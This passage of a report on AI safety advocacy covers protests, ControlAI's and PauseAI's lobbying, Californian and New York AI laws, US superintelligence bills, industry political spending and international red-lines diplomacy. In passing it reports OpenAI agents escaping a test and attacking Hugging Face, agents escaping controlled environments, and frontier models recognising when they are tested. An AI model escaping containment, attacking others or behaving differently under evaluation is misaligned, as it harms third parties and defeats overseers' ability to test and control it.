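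The small crowds also suggest that the protests are not a well-financed deception, because a wealthy sponsor trying to fake a popular uprising would want more than two dozen people on a Thursday morning. But such low turnout is poor evidence that the public supports the marchers.

The AI industry's allies also claim popular support. In February 2026 Build American AI, which is tied to the pro-industry network Leading the Future, said it had more than 500,000 grassroots advocates. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026), these supporters phone congressional offices and sign petitions but do not donate. Both sides use professionals to recruit supporters, so a critic could call either one manufactured, but the same criticism would apply to most trade unions and political parties.

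Whether a sponsor is hiding an interest matters more. Pull the Plug is the most open to that suspicion because its anonymous donor might work for a company that would gain from disruption at Nvidia or OpenAI.

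## Persuading national and state lawmakers

A march may show a government that people are worried about AI, but somebody still has to draft a law, find a lawmaker to propose it and win enough votes. The table lists the usual steps from first contact to a law that companies obey. It can also be used to compare groups' achievements, since a group that says it influenced a parliament could mean any of these steps.

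| Step | What has happened by then | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent message | A voter has written, phoned or visited | Staff may log it and move on |
| Briefing | A campaigner has explained the issue to a lawmaker or their staff | The lawmaker may listen politely and do nothing |
| Public statement | The lawmaker has taken a position under their own name | It costs little and binds nobody |
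| Amendment or bill | A lawmaker has proposed legal text | Most proposals never become law |
| Passage | The legislature has approved it, and a president or governor has signed it where necessary | Negotiators may have removed the main provisions |
| Enforcement | A regulator or court makes companies comply | The penalties may be too small to matter |

### Messages from constituents

In surveys, more than 90% of US congressional staff said a visit or a personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. It tells readers to give their address, explain their worry in their own words and end with one specific request. Form letters count for much less. The surveys record what staff say about their bosses, who may have good reason to look responsive, and they cover only undecided members.

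The British campaign of ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), gives a rough idea of what emailing lawmakers achieves. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that its UK subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, persuading an estimated 5–10 lawmakers to sign its campaign statement. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, or more than 80 hours of volunteers' time if each email took five minutes.

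### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI started contacting UK parliamentarians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. About three staff wrote to lawmakers, asked for a meeting, explained the risk of extinction and then asked for public support. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that most of the lawmakers had never heard anyone explain this risk, and that one frank conversation often won them over.

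By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. lgonza puts the success rate at 48.5% among lawmakers who did not support the campaign before their meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the signatories probably signed by email or before their meeting started.

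The statement says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but does not ask for a ban. Labour had promised this regulation in its election manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban, which is a better measure of support for one than the statement.

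lgonza gives staff time instead of a budget. Three people working for 16 months is about 1,000 working days, or six days for each meeting and eight for each signature. The table turns this into money on the assumption that an employee costs £80,000 a year, including overheads. Its second row charges the campaign for everyone at ControlAI, which had between 9 and 15 staff.

| Whose time counts | Staff-years | Cost per meeting | Cost per signature |
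|---|---|---|---|
| Three UK advisers | 4 | £2,000 | £2,600 |
| The whole organisation, taken as 12 people | 16 | £8,000 | £10,200 |

The figure in the second row is too high because some of those people worked on other countries or on advertising. The figure in the first row leaves out managers and the publicity that may have made lawmakers more willing to meet.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest. The post discloses that its authors belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI could comment on the draft. ControlAI gained about 94 signatures a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But only about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters are MPs, which works out at roughly 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European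 Union, signed up 87 MPs in its first year, though it had a sympathetic press and a rich donor as chairman.

Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign for a climate law won MPs' support faster than ControlAI but used far more people. It had 10–20 staff working on Parliament for three and a half years, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. In that time 412 MPs signed a motion supporting the law, or about 118 a year, though signing such a motion commits them to little. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, which became the Climate Change Act of 2008. If ControlAI won a comparable law after ten times its present effort, it would have spent about 40 staff-years on Parliament, compared with 35–70 staff-years for the Big Ask.

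### What followed the signatures

ControlAI also counts the public declarations that lawmakers it has briefed make about extinction or a ban. There were 21 in Britain when Miotti and colleagues wrote, about one for every six signatories. For example, the Labour peer Hunt argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead the search for an international agreement, partly because the head of MI5 had raised the possibility of AI systems evading human control.

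Miotti and colleagues like such counts because a new graduate can work to increase them without "fooling themselves" about progress. The graduate can reliably tell whether the number of signatures is rising, but that number can rise without a law becoming more likely.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

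On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can evade or disable the authorities. Because a regulator could not safely wait to see whether a system met that definition, the bill also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources a developer would need to build such a system. The strength of the bill's ban would depend largely on how ministers used that power.

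The government said that a ban was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. MPs were due to debate the bill on 13 November, but bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. ControlAI's work in Britain has got as far as a bill in less than two years.

The government's position has moved, but this has not led to a law. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that ministers had still not introduced the regulation promised in the manifesto. In October 2026, ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). The next month, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and promised to make control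 of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

ControlAI's briefings may have made such a speech easier to make, but Burnham gave other reasons. He cited the AI Security Institute's view that AI could outpace human control, and said that AI that builds its own successors had come much closer in recent months. The attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed politicians who had never met a campaigner.

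Part of ControlAI's difficulty is that it mostly meets backbenchers, while the industry meets ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. This does not prove improper influence, because ministers are supposed to meet companies, but ministers also control most of the time in which Parliament could pass a bill. ControlAI does have some experienced allies, including Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who leads its push in the House of Lords (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

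The method seems to work for other people too. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and parliament held several hearings on AI risk. In the United States, with roughly one person, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices.

### Volunteer lobbying by PauseAI

PauseAI's chapters rely more on volunteers. PauseAI UK proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, which MPs held in December 2025. It sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. It has since given written evidence on the cybersecurity bill and sought sponsors for its own amendment. Under the amendment, the AI Security Institute would learn about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. This is a much milder measure than a kill switch, and a minister could more easily accept it. The chapter is also campaigning for a law on developers'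 liability for harm.

A commenter who admires the chapter's director asked how many MPs had used the chapter's speech notes and how many had attended its screening of a film about a Californian AI bill. He remembered hearing that one or two had attended. His questions are fair, because a debate in Parliament can look like spontaneous concern even when campaigners helped write the speeches.

If PauseAI UK's whole annual budget of about £100,000 is counted towards its letter to Google DeepMind, each of the 63 signatures cost about £1,600, less than ControlAI's lower figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to ask a company to keep its word than to tell a government that AI threatens national security. PauseAI UK eventually wants 20 volunteers in every constituency who are ready to turn up at their MP's office. That would take 13,000 people, hundreds of times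 the number who volunteered regularly in spring 2026.

PauseAI US has a full-time lobbyist and runs letter-writing campaigns. In May 2025 it asked supporters to oppose a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and that July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Blocking a law counts under the passage step, but trade unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists also opposed the ban. Any single group's letters probably didn't decide such a lopsided vote.

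### Encode and the Californian bills

Campaigners have had their clearest legislative successes in American states. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by helping to write it and organising support for it, while a legislator introduces it. The youth-led group Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 with Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill.

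SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics to recommend an alternative.

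Wiener returned with SB 53 in 2025, again with Encode as a co-sponsor, and Newsom signed it that September.

| Provision | SB 1047, as passed and vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
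| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Hire an outside auditor | Yes, every year | No |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |

The provisions that survived mostly require companies to disclose information, while those that were dropped would have let the state or an auditor judge whether a model was safe enough. Legislators removed audits from an earlier draft of SB 53, for example.

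It is hard to say how much credit Encode deserves for the law. Newsom's academics had recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and he could hardly reject all the advice he had asked for. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The leading companies already published safety plans voluntarily, so they had to change little to meet that requirement. Yet Newsom appointed the academics because he had vetoed SB 1047, a much tougher bill that Wiener and the sponsors had got through the legislature, and that failed bill probably had more effect than many that become law.

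New York's RAISE Act, which Encode also supported, went through similar bargaining. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the text closer to California's. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The Act keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

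Both laws have passed. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. One fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

### Proposals in Congress

Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would generally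 cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. During the pause, nobody could train or fine-tune these systems. Anyone who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

When and how the pause ends depends heavily on the president. A president who supports the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who opposes it could fill them quickly and write weak rules.

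Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). ControlAI had spent the previous months showing its own draft bill to congressional offices of both parties. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that this draft would ban only superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Sanders and Casar must therefore have got the broader pause from somewhere else. Campaigners had made both the ban and the pause more familiar in Washington, but only an account from the lawmakers' staff could show what difference that made.

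The bill went to committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a friendlier Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the agenda on the new Congress's first day.

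Even a united Democratic Party would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets 41 senators block most bills. It would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto from President Trump, who has resisted such oversight.

More modest proposals have bipartisan support. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills. They cited AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments, so these incidents seem to have persuaded them at least as much as any campaign. In November, more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with a Republican among its three chairs.

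The most detailed proposal came from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Their draft Great American AI Act, nearly 300 pages long, would adopt a national version of the strongest state laws on frontier AI and give more money to the federal centre that tests models. In return, it would override many of the states' own laws on AI development ("preemption"), as the industry has long wanted.

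Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because of preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the advertisements did not mention what the draft would do for safety. After the election, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the national one. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues add that Obernolte had not agreed to these changes.

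### The industry's political money

Leading the Future is a political network built around super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited sums on election advertising if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network wants one light national framework instead of varied state laws, and supports candidates from both parties. In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Such a campaign can also deter other legislators from sponsoring similar bills, because they can see that they might be targeted too.

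In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its opponent, Leading the Future, had started with at least five times as much. Public First may have helped lawmakers who were afraid of the industry's advertisements, but Anthropic, its largest known donor, sells frontier models and could benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to follow. Anthropic's support for SB 53 raises the same doubt, though that law exempts smaller companies from most of its duties.

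Grassroots groups cannot match either network's budget, so they rely on constituents who will notice what a lawmaker does. 80,000 Hours adds that politicians especially fear being blamed for a disaster they could have prevented. A meeting with a constituent puts the warning on record, which makes it harder for the lawmaker to plead ignorance later. The Big Ask is the best British precedent for this approach, because public letters and professional lobbying together got a law through Parliament. But it had far more letter-writers than any AI campaign has, and most people already accepted that climate change was real.

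### Could safety money polarise the issue?

Leicht worries about what happens when employees of AI companies become very rich and start to spend money on politics. Only a handful of safety groups in Washington can use large donations, and most of them favour similar tactics. If all the money goes to them, he expects it to provoke opponents and make politicians suspicious. He thinks that because of the advertisements against Trahan, politicians who care about safety but disagree with the existing coalition on other matters may now keep quiet. He says high-profile spending by the industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject.

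The groups' best defence is that they expected a better offer if they waited, and Trahan's revised bill looks like one because it preserves the stronger state laws and requires more of companies. But the election may explain the revision better than the advertisements do, since a party with large majorities has less need to bargain. The bill may also lack a Republican sponsor. If it passes the House on Democratic votes and then fails in the Senate or is vetoed, Leicht can argue that the groups gave up a modest law for nothing, though he concedes that the original draft would probably have failed anyway.

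Leicht wants donors to fund a wider range of groups, including some that can talk to Republicans and some that would accept preemption in exchange for safety rules. This would make it harder to portray AI safety as one party's cause, but a coalition whose members publicly disagree about preemption would be less able to block a bad bill.

Another reply is that doing too little is also risky. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* estimates that the governance side of the field has three times as many people in research as in advocacy. It accepts that advocacy can make AI policy partisan or entrench a bad law, whereas failed research mostly wastes effort, but argues that anyone who expects transformative AI within five years should accept these risks. The argument is stronger for briefings than for attack advertisements, which are riskier.

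ControlAI thinks its subject is unusually hard to polarise because almost nobody wants to die. This fits its record in Britain quite well, where the MPs who sponsored the kill-switch amendment included John McDonnell, from Labour's left, and Sir Desmond Swayne, a right-wing Conservative. In Congress, however, Sanders and another leading progressive proposed the ban on superintelligence, so Republican voters may first hear of it as a progressive idea.

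Miotti and colleagues estimated that $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), and $500 million about 30%. They admitted that these odds came mostly from gut feeling, and retitled their post after a reader called the original title, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, clickbait. Some critics fear that politicians will take the warnings seriously but draw the wrong conclusion. Another reader argued that earlier warnings about AI had inspired people to found OpenAI and Anthropic. Politicians who learn that AI could be a superweapon might likewise try to build it first.

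One of the post's authors replied that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research whatever anyone tells them, while democracies tend to be more cautious because they spread decisions among many people. The reader pointed out that politics had also produced atomic weapons. Both outcomes are already visible. Burnham now wants human control "at every level" of AI development, while Trump has made beating China a national priority. ControlAI can reduce the danger by describing superintelligence as something no government could control, but it can't control which part of that message politicians remember.

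## Taking part in international rule-making

A national ban on superintelligence would not bind developers in other countries, so ControlAI and PauseAI both want an international agreement. Only governments can negotiate and vote on one, but campaigners can suggest wording, bring evidence and criticise delegates in public.

### Where an outside group can enter

| Entry point | What a group can do | Who still decides |
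|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Comment on a draft | The officials or experts who write the next draft |
| Accredited observer seat | Sit in the room, hand out papers and speak when the chair allows it | Member states, which can also keep a group from getting accreditation |
| Summit side event | Invite delegates to a talk or workshop near the main meeting | Delegates, who choose whether to come and what to do afterwards |
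| Joint statement | Publish a shared demand with well-known signatories | Governments, which need not reply |
| Simultaneous national lobbying | Ask several governments for the same thing before they meet | Each government, and then all of them together |

Groups with observer seats can follow negotiations closely but cannot block a bad result. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has followed the UN talks for years. In November 2026 the countries taking part agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating actual rules, and activists said most states supported work towards a treaty. But the talks run by consensus, so a few determined states can weaken the text, and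 the activists blamed Russia and the United States.

Side events are easier to get into. AI Safety Connect, which brings together researchers, companies and policymakers, began at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 and held an event during that September's UN General Assembly. In a press release published by Electronics Media as *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks* (2025), the organisation presented the event as a sign that AI safety was becoming as urgent an issue as climate change. A well-attended side event is weak evidence of that, since dozens of causes hold one in the same week.

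A federation such as PauseAI is well suited to lobbying several governments at once. Before the Seoul summit in May 2024, its supporters protested in thirteen countries. Such lobbying works best when a group can reach the governments most likely to object, but the federation has no chapter in the United States or China.

### The EU code of practice

A written consultation gives outsiders a better chance of changing specific wording. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, describes how developers of models such as those behind ChatGPT can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission. Nearly 1,000 participants, including civil-society groups, could comment on three drafts. The developers also had separate workshops with the experts.

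Civil-society groups objected that the third draft made it optional for companies to examine many risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The final code requires companies to consider such risks when they identify a model's dangers, but it lists only four that they must always assess in full: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Campaigners worried about catastrophe therefore got more of what they wanted than those worried about discrimination.

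The code also requires outside evaluators for the riskiest models, except in cases such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. It lets each company decide how much risk to accept. Hundreds of participants commented on the same drafts, so changes are hard to trace to any one group.

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the AI Act, on which the code is based, and the Commission can fine developers that break the Act.

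### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning AI uses or capabilities that an international agreement would forbid. InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025) names the organisers as CeSIA, the French AI safety centre; The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

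The signatories included Nobel laureates, former presidents and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out that those companies' chief executives did not sign. PauseAI, Encode, The Midas Project and Apart Research also signed, making the call one of the few things that street campaigners, lobbyists, watchdogs and research volunteers had all endorsed.

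The call did not propose specific red lines. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gives examples but says that scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions. Some examples limit how people use AI, and would forbid governments from letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, or using AI for mass surveillance. Others limit what AI systems can do. Nobody could deploy AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, or build AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. Developers would also have to be able to shut a system down immediately if people lost control of it.

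Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, argues that countries that cannot agree on what they want from AI should at least be able to agree on what it must never do. Almost no government would defend letting a chatbot launch missiles, for example. The organisers call red lines the "lowest common denominator".

Governments find it difficult to turn a shared fear into a rule. They have spent years discussing what counts as human control over a weapon. If the rule on self-improvement requires only authorisation, a company could comply by having a manager approve each step of an almost entirely automated process. Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases models for anyone to download, signed the call even though no developer can shut down the copies on other people's computers.

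The organisers report meeting diplomats from more than twenty countries and holding six workshops in about six months. They say the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety, "surfaced independently" at every workshop. The workshops may not have been very independent, because one campaign convened them and its published examples include all six areas. But the discussions seem to have influenced the campaign. InfoCom's list from the launch has no separate examples on children's safety or mass persuasion, and the website now has both.

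### Who would have to act, and who would check

A month later, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a simpler demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed it. PauseAI has an older and more detailed proposal for a treaty that would pause the training of more powerful general AI systems and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

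| | Red Lines call | Statement on Superintelligence | PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would be forbidden? | Uses and capabilities that governments have yet to choose | Developing superintelligence, until the two conditions hold | Training more powerful general systems unless their safety is guaranteed |
| Who must act? | Governments, by treaty and then national law | It does not specify | Governments, by treaty, and then the new agency |
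| Who would check? | National regulators and an international body modelled on the IAEA | It does not specify | The agency, which would approve training and deployment, with the help of records of AI chip sales |

The Statement on Superintelligence attracted far more signatures than the Red Lines call partly because it was open to everyone, and its brevity probably helped too. People could sign it without choosing between a treaty and a national ban or deciding how to measure public support, both of which negotiators would have to settle.

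The other two proposals would check different things. An inspector enforcing a red line on capability has to test a finished model, and the test may not work. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told delegates in July 2026 that frontier models can recognise when someone is testing them, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Under PauseAI's plan, the agency would have to approve a large training run before it began. Inspectors can find such a run more easily than a dangerous skill, because it needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. This check becomes less useful if developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

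Red lines on how AI is used are even harder to verify. A government would almost certainly have to show inspectors its command system to prove that no AI influences its nuclear decisions.

The comparison with the IAEA also raises a problem with enforcement. The agency cannot punish a country itself, but it can report a breach to the Security Council. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, each have a veto there.

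The Red Lines organisers cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as evidence that middle powers can make binding law without the largest military powers. That treaty could do a lot of good without those powers because each country that joined stopped laying its own mines. An AI treaty without the United States and China would directly restrain few of the companies that worry campaigners. Its members would need to apply indirect pressure, such as closing their markets to models that break the rules. President Emmanuel Macron has suggested something similar for the principles of his own declaration, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

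The Biological Weapons Convention, which the organisers use as an example, weakens their case. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which the convention had no inspectors to discover. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it created an inspection body, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

### The India summit and the UN dialogue

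The organisers planned for governments to endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The UN's scientific panel would publish a brief on which lines were clear enough to verify, and in July the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define them in an outcome document. By the end of the year, the General Assembly or a group of willing countries would invite or launch negotiations on a treaty. This plan fell short of the call, which had demanded an agreement in operation, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the same date.

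The campaign held a workshop at the Delhi summit, but governments did not endorse any red lines. The declaration they issued was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

UN member states agreed to create the Global Dialogue in 2024, and Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) describes its task as "open, transparent and inclusive discussions". A forum with that mandate was unlikely to produce prohibitions. Before its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, outside experts urged it to be more ambitious. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed a roadmap with a common framework for testing frontier models and thresholds for disclosure. In late November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking countries to agree on common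 baselines and evaluation methods, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), so the Dialogue had evidently not settled them. It will next meet in New York in May 2027.

One joint campaign, led by the British children's charity 5Rights on children and AI, did see progress in Geneva. States and UN agencies launched a coalition on children's rights at the Dialogue. 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* presents the coalition as the result of the charity's work. The claim is plausible, though it comes from the campaigner. Governments also find it easy to join a coalition for children, because it doesn't oblige them to slow anything down.

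The scientific panel also published a brief as the General Assembly opened in September, but on a different subject. The brief described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test and attacked Hugging Face.

### The autumn declarations

World leaders moved closer to the campaign's language that month. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed. They wanted mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to consider a new body that would write standards, help verify compliance, and call governments together once a system passed an agreed capability threshold.

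Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call created no agency, set no thresholds and was not binding. None of the leaders listed were from the United States, China, Britain or France.

CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect responded on 24 September with more specific demands. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) focuses on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. It objects that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The groups wanted governments to replace these limits with a common threshold that outsiders could verify, which would close the loophole that lets a manager approve everything.

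On 9 November, Macron hosted a video meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments among the signatories, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The table compares the final text with what the three groups had asked for six weeks earlier.

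| Demand on 24 September | Text on 9 November |
|---|---|
| A common, independently verified threshold for AI that improves itself | Names loss of control as a risk, but sets no threshold |
| An independent authority that enforces safety rules, including on models a company uses only internally | Signatories will follow standards that national authorities set or recognise, with no new authority |
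| Auditors decide what to test and publish what they find | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and signatories publish non-sensitive findings |
| Companies report serious incidents quickly and publicly, and governments prepare an international response that includes shutdowns | Signatories see value in sharing information and in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

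The closest match is on shutting systems down, where developers promised mechanisms to stop models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers a gap, because the attack on Hugging Face had begun in an internal test. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which employees had requested in "A Right to Warn" two years earlier.

CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The comparison supports this, because the signatories weakened or postponed almost everything that would have let an outsider overrule a company. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration gives campaigners new promises to track, but phrases like "where appropriate" will cause the same arguments as Google's Seoul commitment.

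By 23 November, Macron said the signatories included 18 heads of state and government. That day, at a UN co-hosted summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if governments met that request, they would finish almost a year after the Red Lines deadline. In early December 2026, they had not opened treaty negotiations, and an enforceable agreement by the end of the year was no longer possible.

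### Which countries take part

Many countries have had little say in international AI governance. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries, about three-fifths of UN members, belonged to none of the main international initiatives on it. Only seven countries, all rich, belonged to every one, according to UN Geneva (2025). The Global Dialogue, which gives every UN member a voice, was partly meant to correct this.

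The list of organisations behind the Red Lines call looks more global, and includes groups from Bangladesh, Nepal, Nigeria, The Gambia, Brazil and Vietnam. Unlike signing a statement, though, taking part in the work that follows costs money. The campaign held six workshops, two in France and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi, but none in Africa or Latin America.

The organisers' account of the workshops doesn't mention who paid for travel. Governments usually pay for their own delegates, while a volunteer group has to find a donor or use its own funds. If each trip cost $2,000, sending two people to all six workshops would cost $24,000, or 8% of the $300,000 a year that PauseAI says it needs to keep its central team. A small group in Kathmandu would probably have to rely on a Western foundation, which could then influence who speaks for Nepal.

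Wider participation would also change what campaigners are asked to support. At the Barbados summit, participants wanted frontier models kept under human control, which safety groups welcome. They also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips and more investment in AI for poorer countries. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Campaigners for a pause could support this, because a pause on the largest models would leave room for smaller ones. But delegates from countries with little AI may reasonably suspect that a pause would preserve the lead of countries that already have it.

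### Why China has few independent groups

Frontier AI policy depends heavily on China, where campaigners have almost no independent partners. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, attributes this more to a lack of funding than to ideology. Its writer met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time, but jobs were so scarce that for most it remained "more of a hobby".

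Two laws from 2016 explain much of the shortage. The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under public-security supervision. Over the following years, the domestic share of many Chinese nonprofits' funding rose from 10–20% to 80–90%.

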